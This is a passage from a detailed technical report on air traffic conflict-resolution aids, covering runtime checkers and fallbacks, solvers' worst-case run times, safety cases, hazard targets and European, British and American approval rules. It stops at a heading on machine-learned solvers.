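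The user still has to trust the compiler that turns the C program into machine code. For rounded arithmetic, the tool normally proves only that both versions do the same operations in the same order. Scott and colleagues also distinguish verifying that the code matches its specification from validating that the specification describes the right behavior. For example, a verified checker that tests only separation would still approve a turn into a thunderstorm if it kept the aircraft separated.

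### Guards and their fallbacks

When a checker blocks a bad advisory, the system needs a fallback. The Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha, provides one. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts as a high-performance software controller with no guarantee of safety, a simple safe software controller, and a monitor that selects which of the two is in charge. Engineers have used the architecture in aircraft flight control and in spacecraft.

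In a conflict-resolution aid, the solver is the high-performance part and the checker is the monitor. If the controller approves each clearance, the fallback can be to show no advisory, and the controller then works as they would without the aid. This fallback gives much weaker protection when the software issues clearances itself. In NASA's simulation of near-full automation, each sector had twice its normal traffic, and a controller could hardly take over all of it at once. The fallback would then have to be a second program with a simple rule, such as sending one of the two aircraft to a free level.

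The monitor must switch to the fallback while there is still time for it to work. In the crossing pair, B must be 1,000 feet below A before the two come within 5 NM of each other, in about 9.9 minutes. Allowing two minutes for the descent and 49 seconds for people to respond, the upper limit in the FAA's tests, leaves the solver about seven minutes before the monitor must switch. If the assumed descent rate is only 200 feet a minute, the solver has about four minutes.

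Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer identify this as a general limit of Simplex in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026). The monitor can allow only situations from which the fallback is certified to recover, so a pessimistic certificate makes the monitor intervene too often. Their system reduces the problem by choosing among several fallbacks according to the situation, and it kept a path-following robot safe when they deliberately introduced faults. An aid could similarly keep a climb, a descent and a turn in reserve, but each would need to be checked against the surrounding traffic.

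Controllers who use ensured separation already have something like a fallback, because the aircraft stay safe even if the next clearance is blocked. A solver loses this protection if it relies on a later turn to complete an earlier resolution.

### Errors that pass both the solver and the checker

Suppose a data fault makes A appear where it was 30 seconds ago, 4 NM behind its true position. A solver using this position could advise turning B 5 degrees right to pass in front of A, with a predicted gap of 5.2 NM. A checker using the same position would also calculate 5.2 NM and approve the advisory, but the aircraft would actually pass 2.2 NM apart. On a solution-space display, the fault would shift the direction from B to A by only 1.4 degrees, which a controller would probably not notice. If the solver and checker shared an error in the wind forecast, the checker could likewise approve an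 unsafe advisory.

*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) argues that putting a monitor beside a solver does not make the two independent. The safety case has to examine the sensors, power, processors and communications they share. It also has to show that the monitor detects danger early enough and that the fallback can keep the system safe.

Two copies of the same program offer little protection against a design fault, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) also notes. Britain had an example in August 2023, although it involved a system that processes flight plans, not a solver. NATS found that one flight plan contained two different waypoints with the same name, and that both the primary system and its backup went into a fail-safe mode. The backup had separate hardware, power and data feeds, according to The Stack, but applied the same logic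 to the same plan. Computer Weekly reports that the primary system had acted as programmed, to keep potentially unsafe information from reaching controllers. Safety was maintained, but staff had to process flight plans by hand. The head of the independent review said in Aviation News that the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers.

A checker with its own trajectory prediction would catch more errors than one that reuses the solver's. NASA's Tactical Separation-Assured Flight Environment (TSAFE) takes this approach, using a separate monitor to check only the next few minutes for conflicts the main solver has missed. The short look-ahead makes simple predictions more dependable but leaves less time to act. A faulty radar track could still cause errors in both programs. Their predictions will also sometimes differ when the solver is right, so the checker will block some good advisories.

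Blocking an advisory also leaves the conflict unsolved. The solver can send the checker several candidates in order of preference, so that the aid shows the best one that passes. If they all fail, the controller has to find a resolution with less time left.

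## Why must the solver's worst-case run time be known?

Advice is useful only if it arrives while the aircraft can still act on it. For the crossing pair, turning B 3 degrees left gives a gap of 5.9 NM if B turns at once. The gap shrinks the longer B waits, and if B starts the turn after 2.9 minutes, the aircraft will pass less than 5 NM apart. If a solver took three minutes to find this turn, its advice would be correct for the positions it started from but unsafe by the time the controller read it.

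### The time budget

The controller and pilot use some of those 2.9 minutes. If they take 49 seconds, the upper limit in the FAA's tests, the solver has about two minutes to find the turn.

Some conflicts are detected much later, for example when a pilot turns less than instructed. The table shows how much time the solver has left if resolving the conflict requires a 1,000-foot descent that takes two minutes.

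| Time to loss of separation when the solver starts | Controller and pilot | Descent | Left for the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 minutes (the crossing pair) | 49 s | 2 min | 7 min |
| 5 minutes | 49 s | 2 min | 2 min 11 s |
| 3 minutes | 49 s | 2 min | 11 s |
| 2 minutes | 49 s | 2 min | None |

A correct plan also depends on knowing the solver's run time. The aircraft keep flying while the solver runs, so it has to plan from where they will be when the clearance takes effect. *Plan-and-Avoid* (2026) describes a system for coordinating aircraft in the air. The system caps the optimisation at one second, adds the time for path planning and datalink, and starts no manoeuvre before that total has passed. In one test case the total was about four seconds.

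Granger, Durand and Alliot (1997), in *Optimal Resolution of En Route Conflicts*, use a much longer cycle. Their solver reruns every three minutes, and each run treats the next three minutes of every flight as fixed. A conflict that appears just after a run starts may wait three minutes for the next run and three more for its result. They therefore require the look-ahead time to be at least twice the cycle, and use 12 minutes in their tests.

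A controller who tries out changes on the screen needs a much faster response. Zou and colleagues aim for 100 to 200 milliseconds, roughly human reaction time, so that the display keeps up with the controller.

### Why a good average is not enough

A solver can be fast on average and still be late when traffic is heavy, which is when controllers most need help. *Towards AI-based Air Traffic Control* (Srivatsa, Ganti and colleagues, 2021) reports such a case. IBM and LFV, the Swedish air navigation service provider, built a solver and let it control simulated traffic in 20 runs of about two and a half hours each. The sector peaked at 17 to 21 aircraft in the ten normal runs and at 25 to 29 in the other ten. The busier runs had about 40 per cent more aircraft but nearly twice as many predicted conflicts (309 against 160), roughly as expected, because the number of aircraft pairs grows with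 the square of the number of aircraft.

Aircraft lost separation twice in the normal runs and six times in the busy ones. Srivatsa and colleagues blame most of these losses on the solver's assumption that every aircraft climbs at 1,000 feet a minute. In two of the busy runs, they also blame "congestion" in the solver, which gave an instruction too late in one run and gave none in the other.

The solver considered changes in fixed steps of 0.01 Mach, 5 degrees and 1,000 feet. With up to five steps of speed and three each of heading and level, in either direction, one aircraft has 11 × 7 × 7 = 539 possible combinations. The system re-examined an aircraft each time its radar report arrived, which was every second. With 26 aircraft, a single copy of the program has an average of 38 milliseconds for each report. If a few searches take longer, reports queue up and the solver falls behind the traffic.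 The designer therefore has to limit both each search and the amount of work that can be waiting.

### How the search grows

The problem is hard because the solver must choose which aircraft in each pair passes first, and ten aircraft allow up to 35 trillion arrangements. Medioni (1995) first fixes this order and the direction in which each aircraft turns. The remaining problem is a linear optimisation, which standard methods solve quickly.

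Counting manoeuvres instead of orders gives even larger numbers. In *A New Framework for Solving En-Route Conflicts*, Allignol, Barnier and colleagues (2013) give each aircraft five places to start a turn, six angles and five lengths of detour. With the option of not turning, that makes 151 manoeuvres. Ten aircraft then have $151^{10}$ combinations, about $6 \times 10^{21}$, and a computer testing a billion of them every second would need nearly 200,000 years. Practical solvers avoid testing every combination by discarding large groups at once, but how many they can discard depends on the traffic.

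People sometimes overstate what has been proved about the problem's difficulty. *Safe and wind-aware synchronous path planning* (2026) writes the choice of paths as an integer program, a set of yes-or-no decisions under linear constraints, and points out that such programs are NP-complete. A proposed answer is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. That classification does not show that resolving conflicts is hard, because easy problems can also be written as integer programs.

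A more direct argument starts with three free flight levels. Each aircraft must take one, and any two aircraft with conflicting tracks must take different ones. If any pattern of conflicts is possible, this is the same problem as colouring the points of a network with three colours so that linked points differ, which is NP-complete. (With two colours it is easy.) But the routes in a real sector may never produce the hard patterns, and NP-completeness does not determine how long a solver takes on ten aircraft.

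Most real conflicts involve few aircraft. Granger and colleagues ran their solver on a day's traffic over France in May 1999, with 7,540 aircraft, and grouped aircraft whose conflicts were linked (the paper's archive record gives its date as 1997). Of the 8,025 groups, 79 per cent were pairs and only five had ten or more aircraft. The solver resolved all the conflicts, although in these runs it knew every aircraft's speed exactly. The average run time over such a day would mostly reflect pairs and would be a poor guide to the run time for the largest group, which had 13 aircraft.

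The number of aircraft does not reliably predict run time either. *Complex Number Formulation and Convex Relaxations for Aircraft Conflict Resolution* (2017) tests an integer-programming method with a limit of 300 seconds. When aircraft started around a circle and flew towards its centre, the method found the proven best solution in every case with up to ten aircraft, and took less than a second with up to seven. In randomised versions of this test with 30 aircraft, it found the best solution in 83 of 100 cases. A developer who tested only random traffic could miss much smaller cases that take longer.

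### Comparing the solvers

Allignol and colleagues compared two methods on the same conflicts, in which 5 to 20 aircraft converged from about 70 NM away. An evolutionary algorithm starts with random sets of manoeuvres, keeps the better ones, and combines and alters them. It can handle very large problems, but cannot prove that a solution is the best or that none exists. Constraint programming searches systematically, backtracking when it reaches a dead end. Each time it finds a solution, it looks for a better one, and if it finishes the search without finding one, the last solution found is the best.

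Both methods can stop at any moment and return the best solution found so far. In almost every case the first solution came within seconds, so a controller could use it or wait for a better one. When no solution existed, constraint programming proved it within a second. Without that proof, a controller might keep waiting for an answer when the solver needs more manoeuvres to choose from, such as changes of level.

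The reported times omit the step before either method starts, in which a program tests every pair of manoeuvres for every pair of aircraft. For 20 aircraft, this means 4.3 million tests. In the example Allignol and colleagues give, this step took more than nine minutes on one processor and about ten seconds on 64. An aid's run time would have to include it.

Kent and colleagues' agent, Mallard, works through a ranked list of standard manoeuvres. It takes the earliest conflict, tries the first manoeuvre on the list, and simulates the whole sector again. If conflicts remain, it moves on to the next conflict, and it backtracks if it has not found a safe plan after three steps. It accepts the first complete plan that works. If no plan works, it sends both aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts the controller.

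This search is certain to end. With six manoeuvres for each conflict and a limit of three steps, it needs at most 1 + 6 + 36 + 216 = 259 simulations of the sector. But Kent and colleagues report no run times, and a limit on the number of simulations limits the total run time only if the time for each simulation is also limited. As the algorithm is written, four unrelated conflicts would exceed the three-step limit even if each had an easy solution, unless one manoeuvre happened to resolve two of them. Kent and colleagues say the limit can be raised, but with ten steps the last one alone could require about 60 million simulations.

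| Solver | Traffic and computer | Measured time | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer programming (*Complex Number Formulation*) | Up to 7 aircraft meeting at one point | Under 1 s | Stops at 300 s, perhaps without the best solution |
| Constraint programming (Allignol and colleagues) | 10 or 20 aircraft, eight-core 3.4 GHz workstation | Average 0.2–1.0 s for 10, 58–80 s for 20 | Stops at 300 s |
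| Evolutionary algorithm (Allignol and colleagues) | The same | Average 0.4–1.4 s for 10, 96–274 s for 20 | Stops at 300 s |
| Ranked list (Kent and colleagues) | Simplified scenarios | Not reported | Ends after a limited number of simulations, then uses a fallback |
| Lattice search (Srivatsa and colleagues) | 17–29 aircraft at the busiest moment, cloud computers | Not reported | Limited number of options per search |
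| Solution-space path planner (Zou and colleagues) | 2–20 aircraft, 2.3 GHz laptop | Average 3.7 ms per path | None stated |

The times for constraint programming and the evolutionary algorithm show how long each run took to find its best solution, so they overstate the wait for a usable one. The 300-second limit also lowers the averages. An average of 274 seconds suggests that many runs were still finding improvements shortly before they had to stop.

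Two other kinds of solver avoid searching while the controller waits. One looks up the answer in a table computed in advance, which takes almost the same time for every conflict, but the table grows quickly with the number of aircraft. Describing two aircraft in level flight takes five numbers: two for relative position, one for relative heading and two for speed. With 50 values of each, the table has about 310 million entries. A third aircraft adds four more numbers and makes the table about six million times larger, so this approach suits pairs better than whole sectors.

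An ordinary neural network used as the solver does the same arithmetic for every input, so its run time is nearly constant and easy to limit. A language model that writes out its reasoning is an exception, because the length of its text varies. But the arithmetic does not show why the output should be safe, so the time budget must also cover checking the output and producing a second answer if the first fails the check.

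### The solution-space path planner

The fastest time in the table belongs to the planner that Zou and colleagues published in July 2026. It plans a path for one aircraft at a time and treats the paths of the others as fixed. Twenty aircraft therefore need 20 searches, and the planner never considers all the combinations. For each aircraft it works as follows:

1. Lay a grid over the sector, with cells 5 or 2.5 NM wide.
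2. From the aircraft's position, find every cell it could fly to in a straight line. Leave out cells that need a turn of more than 60 degrees, are less than 10 NM away or would make the flight more than five minutes late.
3. Remove the cells that would bring the aircraft within 5 NM of another on the way, or take it through closed airspace.
4. Among all the cells reached so far, pick the one with the lowest total of time flown and direct flying time to the exit. Repeat from there until the path reaches the exit.

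Much of the speed comes from how the planner does step 3. The fastest version works out where a conflict would occur on each heading and treats those places as walls. A single outward scan then finds every cell that is not hidden behind a wall, so the planner does not have to test the route to each cell separately. A display can show the controller the same walls to explain why a route is blocked.

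Zou and colleagues tested the planner on simulated traffic in Maastricht's Delta sector, with 100 random scenarios for each number of aircraft. All the aircraft entered at once on the same level, and the direct routes of 20 aircraft could cross about 100 times. On the 5 NM grid, with up to five waypoints in a detour, the fastest version averaged 3.69 milliseconds per path and found a conflict-free path for 98.52 per cent of aircraft. Testing each route by distance took 12.53 milliseconds but succeeded for 99.67 per cent. A third method, which compares the times at which aircraft occupy each cell, succeeded for 91.58 per cent on average and about 80 per cent with 20 aircraft. Allowing only one waypoint made success much less likely in heavy traffic.

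These are percentages of aircraft, not of scenarios. If each of 20 aircraft had a 98.52 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, at least one would fail in about a quarter of scenarios. An aircraft that failed kept its original route, including the conflict.

The planner sometimes fails partly because it stores only one way of reaching each cell. The direction of arrival limits the next turn, so the planner may miss a path that another way in would have allowed. A second version stores every pair of cells and succeeds slightly more often, but it is 3.77 times slower on the coarse grid and usually takes more than a second on the fine one. Neither version always finds the best path, because the next stretch may be blocked for an aircraft that reaches a waypoint early but clear for one that arrives ten minutes later.

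All these times are averages, and Zou and colleagues do not state a worst case. One can be estimated, because the algorithm never expands the same cell twice. A sector 100 NM square has 400 cells on the coarse grid, so the first version needs at most 400 expansions. At an average of 0.16 milliseconds each, they take 63 milliseconds. The second version could expand up to 160,000 pairs of cells, which would take 25 seconds at the same rate. A guarantee would need to use the longest expansion time instead of the average.

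The tests also used simplified flight, in which every aircraft stayed level at a constant speed, turned instantly and followed its path exactly. Zou and colleagues suggest allowing for the resulting errors with a larger separation buffer, which would leave fewer free cells.

### How to establish a limit

A developer can measure a program's run time, calculate its worst case from the code, or force it to stop.

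Measurement is the easiest method but gives the least information about rare cases. The statistical rule that limits conclusions from NASA's simulated conflicts also applies here. Even if 10,000 test runs all finish on time, the true rate of late runs could still be about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a solver that reruns every four seconds would give about six late answers a day. Real traffic may also contain harder cases than the tests did.

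Static analysis calculates an upper limit on run time without running the program. It finds the longest possible route through the code, using a maximum number of repeats for each loop and a model of how long the processor takes for each instruction. This suits a checker, which makes a known number of comparisons, but is much harder for a solver that searches until it finds an answer. Run time also depends on the programming language and hardware. Zou and colleagues wrote their planner in JavaScript, whose automatic memory management can pause a program at unpredictable moments. Spreading the work over several processors lowers the average time, but they may delay one another when they share memory, which makes the worst case harder to calculate.

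DO-278A, the main software standard for ground-based air traffic systems, and DO-178C, its counterpart for airborne software, require code reviewers to check worst-case timing at the more demanding assurance levels. The system's own requirements, not the standards, set the time limit, and the developer must show that the software meets it.

The developer of a solver that takes milliseconds and has minutes available does not have to prove how long a complete search would take, because a separate timer can stop it. But *Safe and wind-aware synchronous path planning* notes that, under its own stopping rules, the search is guaranteed to end but may not find a solution. A safer design first finds and checks a simple resolution, such as a move to a free level, then spends the remaining time looking for a better one. If even the simple resolution is unavailable, the aid should tell the controller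 immediately. The developer still has to find out how often the solver runs out of time in heavy traffic, because if the timer usually stops the search then, controllers get the crudest advice when they are busiest.

### The same advice for the same traffic

A solver that stops after a fixed time, such as two seconds, may give different advice for the same traffic when the computer is busy, because it gets through fewer options. Limiting the number of steps instead avoids this, with a timer as a backup. An evolutionary algorithm also uses random numbers, so it needs the same random seed each time to give the same result. Without this repeatability, investigators might be unable to reproduce the advice a controller received before an incident.

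Even a repeatable solver can change its advice after a tiny change in the traffic. Suppose aircraft A and B are both 80 NM from the crossing point and due there at the same time. B can avoid the conflict by turning about 5 degrees either way. The smallest turn is to the left if the next radar report puts B a second late, and to the right if it puts B a second early. A solver that always advised the smallest turn could switch sides at every update while the controller was still reading the advice. The usual remedy is to keep the existing advice unless it becomes unsafe or a new option is better by a set margin.

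The path planner has a similar weakness, because each aircraft has to avoid those that planned before it. If two aircraft swap places in the queue, their paths and those of every aircraft behind them may change. Kent and colleagues report that solvers trained by trial and error also often make frequent small changes to heading or speed, which would give pilots too much work. One remedy is to combine these changes into a single instruction.

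Reversing a manoeuvre that a pilot has begun is harder than changing a line on a screen. Granger and colleagues do not let their solver revise a manoeuvre that has begun, so they start each one as late as possible, when predictions are better. Under Mallard's more flexible rule, an aircraft that has moved right may move further right, but not back to the left until the conflict has passed.

A case from the Swedish simulations shows why some revision is necessary. The solver issued a 5-degree turn, but the simulated pilot turned only 2 degrees, which raised the predicted gap from 2.9 to 4.4 NM. The solver issued another 5-degree turn, and the pilot again turned only 2, which raised the gap to 5.8 NM. Only a third instruction achieved the required 6.1 NM. Granger and colleagues' rule, applied strictly, would have prevented these corrections, while Mallard's would have allowed them because all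 three turns were in the same direction. But Mallard's rule could block a necessary reversal, for example if the pilot reported a storm on the right.

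## What must a regulator be shown before an aid is used?

Before controllers use an aid on live traffic, the service provider must show that the service will be acceptably safe with the aid in use. This covers the solver, the display, the procedures, the controllers' training and the plan for equipment failure. Providers and regulators have an established way of doing this for conventional software, whose behaviour engineers have specified in advance.

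The provider shows the regulator a safety argument, often called a safety case. EUROCONTROL's *Safety Case Development Manual* (2006) puts the burden of proof on the provider, so having found no danger is not enough. The manual quotes the inquiry into the 1988 explosion of the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea. The inquiry held that a company should write a safety case mainly to assure itself, and only second to convince a regulator.

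The work has six steps:

1. Describe what will change.
2. Find the hazards, meaning the ways in which the changed service could put aircraft at risk.
3. Grade how severe each hazard is, allowing for whatever would still prevent a collision.
4. Set safety requirements that keep each hazard rare enough or limit its effects.
5. Give each piece of software an assurance level, which determines how much evidence it needs.
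6. Produce the evidence.

### Describing the change

EUROCONTROL's *FASTI Preliminary Safety Case* (2008) illustrates the first step. FASTI, the First ATC Support Tools Implementation programme, offered European providers a medium-term conflict detector, electronic coordination between sectors, and software that warns when an aircraft strays from its clearance. Controllers could use the detector to test changes they proposed.

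The document first defines a baseline for judging whether a change is safe: two controllers per sector with basic flight-data processing. It then describes air traffic control as a series of barriers that each stop some potential collisions. These are airspace design, flow management, the planner, the tactical controller, a late intervention by either controller, the pilots and finally "providence", the chance that the aircraft miss each other anyway. The barriers are not independent. If a controller types in the wrong cleared level, that error could defeat the planner, the tactical controller and the late intervention together.

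The document also makes the software responsible for detecting conflicts under prescribed conditions and warning the controller when it cannot, while the controller is responsible for issuing clearances that keep aircraft apart. An aid that proposes clearances also needs a rule for who confirms that a proposal is safe, and how.

EUROCONTROL concluded that the FASTI design could be safe, but wanted simulations and more input from providers. It left the rest of the safety argument to each provider, because a generic document cannot show that a particular control room is safe.

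### Hazards and targets

The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution PJ10-02a* (2019) goes further by giving figures. It assesses improvements to existing aids that help planners and tactical controllers detect and resolve conflicts. The improvements come mainly from giving the software better data from the aircraft.

For the crossing pair, an aid could fail in at least four ways. It could give a wrong advisory, such as a turn that takes B towards A. It could miss the conflict and give no advisory. It could advise the 3-degree left turn after three minutes, when that turn no longer works. Or its display could freeze and leave the controller looking at positions a minute old, when the aircraft would have since moved 11 NM closer together.

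The SESAR assessment instead groups failures by whether a tool does too little or too much, such as raising false alarms. The table lists some of the resulting hazards and the maximum frequency allowed for each.

| Hazard | What should still prevent harm | Target per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| The planner's aid misleads the planner, who fails to act | The tactical controller's aid, or either controller noticing | 1.67 × 10⁻⁴ (1 in 6,000) |
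| The tactical controller's aid misleads the controller into missing a conflict | The controller's own scan of the radar, or the short-term conflict alert | 2 × 10⁻⁶ (1 in 500,000) |
| The tactical controller's aid offers nuisance resolutions, and the controller misses a conflict | Other tools, or the short-term conflict alert | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| The tactical controller's aid fails and the controller notices | Working without it and reducing traffic | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
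| The tactical controller misunderstands an aid that is working | Training, or a question from the planner | 1.67 × 10⁻⁴ |

Each target comes from the formula

$$\text{target}=\frac{F}{N\times I}.$$

$F$ is the highest tolerable frequency of the outcome, which depends on the last remaining barrier. $N$ is the number of hazards assumed to lead to that outcome, and $F$ is divided equally among them. $I$ adjusts for factors such as how many aircraft are exposed, and is 2 here. If the tactical controller is misled and only the last-minute defences on the ground remain, $F$ is 10⁻⁴ and $N$ is 25, so the target is 10⁻⁴ / 50 = 2 × 10⁻⁶.

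A flight hour is one aircraft flying for one hour. A sector with 20 aircraft accumulates 20 flight hours every hour, so once per 500,000 flight hours means once in 25,000 hours, or nearly three years, of continuous operation.

The grading assumes that a controller is there to catch the error. The same formula would give 5 × 10⁻⁷ if only the aircraft's collision-avoidance equipment remained, and 10⁻⁷ if only chance remained. An aid that issues clearances itself could therefore need a target up to 20 times stricter than an aid that advises a controller.

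### Where the assessment is weak

The SESAR assessment assumes that both controllers keep looking for conflicts themselves while the tools also detect them. But EUROCONTROL claimed as a benefit of FASTI that planners would rely less on vigilance and spend less time scanning. If controllers do scan less, the barrier the targets depend on is weaker than the assessment assumes.

Some of the targets are also hard to take literally. The one for nuisance alerts to the tactical controller is 2 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, or one false alarm in nearly three years for the sector above. Controllers already work with detectors that raise far more false alarms than that. The figure makes sense only for false alarms that cause a controller to miss a real conflict, a condition that appears in the description of the hazard but not in the final wording of the target. (Another hazard, number 3, has a target but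 no description.)

The list has no separate entry for a late advisory or a frozen display. A freeze counts as a detected failure if the controller notices it and as misleading information otherwise. The assessment does discuss delay in one source of data, the predicted paths that aircraft send to the ground. The relevant standard allows 90 seconds for 95 per cent of these messages, and the crossing pair would close by 17 NM in that time. The trials that used such data simulated it without transmission delay.

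The assessment is least convincing on weather. A solver that does not account for storms can turn an aircraft into one, as the FAA's 1991 prototype could. Yet the assessment concludes that resolutions should not affect how often aircraft meet severe weather, because the software does not use weather when it computes them. It does address storms elsewhere, as an abnormal condition in which controllers may have to switch off the medium-term detector.

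### From requirements to software evidence

A safety requirement can apply to controllers as well as software. In one SESAR trial, the French service provider tried to reduce false alarms with a detector that ignored conflicts an aircraft might meet while climbing to the level at which it would leave the sector. Controllers would get no warning of these conflicts before they cleared the climb, so the safety assessment requires them to test each such clearance in the software first. This requirement works only if busy controllers remember the extra step.

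The requirements on an aid's software determine its assurance level. DO-278A, published in Europe as ED-109A, has six levels, from AL1 for the most critical software to AL6, which requires no evidence. At the higher levels, developers must trace every requirement through the design and code to a test, more of the checking must be independent, and the tests must cover more of the program. At AL3 the tests must run every statement. At AL2 they must also produce each outcome of every decision, and at AL1 they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the decision's outcome.

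ED-153, a European guideline for service providers, has four levels. The level depends on how severe the effect of a software failure could be and how likely the failure is to cause it.

Separating the solver from its checker can reduce the evidence required for the solver. If the checker reliably blocks unsafe advisories, a fault in the solver is less likely to harm anyone, so the solver may qualify for a lower assurance level. The checker then needs the stricter evidence, which is easier to produce for a much smaller program. The provider must also justify the separation, because the solver and checker may share faulty data.

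An assurance level such as AL2 describes how much care developers took, and nobody can convert it into a number of failures per flight hour. Deciding whether the evidence about the software meets the target of 2 × 10⁻⁶ therefore requires judgement.

### Why testing alone is not enough

A provider might hope to avoid that judgement by running the aid until it has proved itself. Suppose the aid fails at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance that it runs for $n$ hours without failing is $e^{-\lambda n}$. If it does so, the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence is the one for which that chance is 5 per cent:

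$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05,\qquad \lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

To show a rate below one in ten million per hour, the aid would have to run for 30 million hours without a failure, which would take one copy about 3,400 years. A single failure would raise the total to about 47 million hours, and if the developer changed the software to fix the fault, strictly speaking the count would start again.

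SESAR's limit on how often an aid may mislead the tactical controller is easier to test, requiring 1.5 million flight hours without a failure. But a 68-hour trial, as long as the FAA's in 1992, with 20 aircraft always on the screen would yield only 1,360 flight hours, about a thousandth of what is needed.

Developers can test a solver much faster than real time. A hundred computers, each running at a thousand times normal speed, would simulate 30 million hours in 300 hours. The results are useful evidence, but only about failures that the simulation can produce. If it doesn't include storms or faulty radar tracks, running it for longer will not show how the solver handles them. Controllers cannot be sped up, so the hazard of a misled or confused controller still has to be tested in real time.

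### What structure adds

Because testing falls so far short, regulators look for reasons why a failure cannot happen or cannot do harm. The aid's design can provide some of these reasons.

Suppose tests show that a solver gives an unsafe advisory less than once in 1,000 hours, and that its checker misses fewer than one unsafe advisory in 1,000. If the two fail independently, an unsafe advisory reaches the controller less than once in a million hours. The provider could support this by running the solver for 3,000 hours without an unsafe advisory and showing that the checker blocks all of 3,000 deliberately unsafe advisories. Each result would have 95 per cent confidence, so confidence in both together would be at least 90 per cent. Testing the whole aid directly would take three million hours.

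The calculation is weak because it assumes that the two programs fail independently. If a data fault that causes errors in both programs occurs once in 100,000 hours, it alone makes unsafe advisories ten times as frequent as calculated. The SESAR assessment identified this problem in an Italian trial, where detection and resolution used the same aircraft data, so a fault in the data could mislead the planner and the tactical controller at the same time. For most of the other trials, the assessment's model was too coarse to identify common causes of failure. The assessment also did not cover the safety of the detailed physical design, because the team had not been given enough technical information.

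A proof like the one for NASA's conflict detector can replace some of the testing. The provider then has to show that the proof's assumptions hold in its own airspace, which is a smaller and more familiar task than showing that a complicated search never goes wrong. A timer with a simple fallback limits how late an advisory can be.

### The rules in Europe, Britain and the United States

European law regulates changes to the service separately from the equipment. Regulation 2017/373 governs changes to the "functional system", which includes people, procedures and equipment. A provider must notify its national authority of a planned change and build an argument that the change will meet its safety criteria and continue to meet them. The authority must review the argument if the possible consequences are serious enough and the argument is likely to be complex or unfamiliar to the provider.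 When the authority reviews a change, the provider must wait for its approval. An aid that proposes clearances would very probably need review.

*Easy Access Rules for ATM/ANS* (2024), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), collects two 2023 regulations on ground equipment. Regulation 2023/1769 covers the approval of organisations that design or make the equipment, and Regulation 2023/1768 sorts the equipment into three groups.

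| Equipment | What it needs | Who issues it |
|---|---|---|
| Controller–pilot communications, and air traffic control equipment that enables separation or the prevention of collisions | Certificate | EASA |
| Communications between ground stations, navigation and surveillance | Declaration of design compliance | An approved manufacturer |
| Flow management, weather, aeronautical information and most other equipment | Statement of compliance | The service provider, or an approved manufacturer at its request |

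The regulation does not mention conflict-resolution aids, but software that tells a controller how to separate two aircraft appears to belong in the top row. According to the preamble, air traffic control equipment gets the strictest treatment because this service issues the instructions that keep aircraft apart. A flow-management system like the FAA's SMART would need only a statement of compliance.

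According to EASA's *ATM/ANS Equipment Attestation*, an approved organisation applies for a certificate with a plan for demonstrating compliance. It then carries out the plan and signs a declaration of the equipment's performance. EASA investigates and, if satisfied, issues a certificate with no expiry date.

For now, however, a provider can avoid most of this. Until 12 September 2028, it may put equipment that belongs in the top row into operation with only a statement of compliance. From the next day, that equipment counts as certified unless EASA, which has until September 2030 to evaluate it, finds it inadequate. The transition relaxes only the approval of the solver, so the provider must still make its argument for using it under Regulation 2017/373. A new or modified software function requires a new statement, because it is a major change under EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance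 and Guidance Material* (2023). These details may change, since EASA consulted on revised guidance until January 2026 and on revised technical specifications until March.

Britain kept Regulation 2017/373 when it left the EU, so a British provider makes much the same argument to the Civil Aviation Authority. The 2023 equipment regulations came later and do not apply in Britain. A manufacturer's European certificate could support a British provider's argument but would not be enough on its own.

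In the United States, the FAA calls the process safety risk management. Its staff describe the system, identify hazards, analyse and assess the risk of each, and decide how to treat it. They place each hazard on a grid by severity, from minimal to catastrophic, and likelihood, from frequent to extremely improbable. They must reduce any high risk before the change goes ahead. Because the FAA also runs air traffic services, its Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service acts as a regulator inside the agency.

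According to EASA's *Application for DPO*, the EU-US agreement on recognising each other's approvals does not cover ground equipment for air traffic control. An American manufacturer can apply to EASA but must go through the European process, even if its equipment is already approved in the United States.

### Does caution cost safety?

Approval takes time, and an aid cannot prevent losses of separation until it is in use. If an aid would prevent ten losses of separation a year and cause one, each year of delay results in nine more than if the aid were in use. Delaying approval to gather more evidence is therefore worthwhile only if that evidence has a good enough chance of revealing a serious fault.

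ARIBA, a European research project on certification, concluded in its *Final Report for Publication* (1999) that the certification process had "grown out of control". Investors knew that they might wait decades for a return. The report partly blamed regulators, but said providers also hesitated because new systems could make unusual situations harder to control while growing traffic increased their responsibility. It also criticised established safety assessment methods for treating controllers only as a source of error, although they often rescue situations that have gone wrong. Such an assessment would undervalue controllers' ability to catch bad advisories, and so make an advisory aid look more dangerous than it is.

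The risk of blame may also make regulators more cautious. If an approved aid gives bad advice, investigators can trace the incident to the software and the people who approved it. But if a conflict occurs that an aid still awaiting approval would have prevented, investigators record it as a controller's mistake.

The complaint is weaker for solvers than for conflict detectors, because nobody has yet shown how many losses of separation a solver prevents. The improvement in the FAA's 2013 test, for example, may have come from displaying the conflicts rather than from the advice. Providers may also use an aid to handle more traffic instead of making the same traffic safer. EUROCONTROL expected FASTI to allow more direct routes and fewer constraints on controllers, and left it to each provider and its regulator to balance safety against efficiency.

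A provider can reduce the drawbacks of waiting by introducing the aid in stages. EUROCONTROL's *Completing the FASTI Safety Case* (2008) includes shadow-mode operation, in which the new system runs on live traffic without controlling it, and continued monitoring after the system enters service. The Maastricht centre handles 5,500 flights on a busy day. If each spent 20 minutes in its airspace, a solver in shadow mode there would, at that rate, accumulate the 1.5 million flight hours needed for SESAR's strictest target in about 27 months. The provider could then measure how often the solver gave unsafe advice, but not how often a controller would have followed it.

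## Can a machine-learned solver be approved?

No rule forbids a service provider from using a machine-learned solver, but by late 2026 neither EASA nor the FAA had finished the rules for approving one. Such a solver learns its behaviour from examples, or from trial and error in a simulator, instead of following instructions its developers wrote. Conventional assurance depends on such instructions, so regulators have had to work out what else it could depend on.

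### What breaks when behaviour is learned

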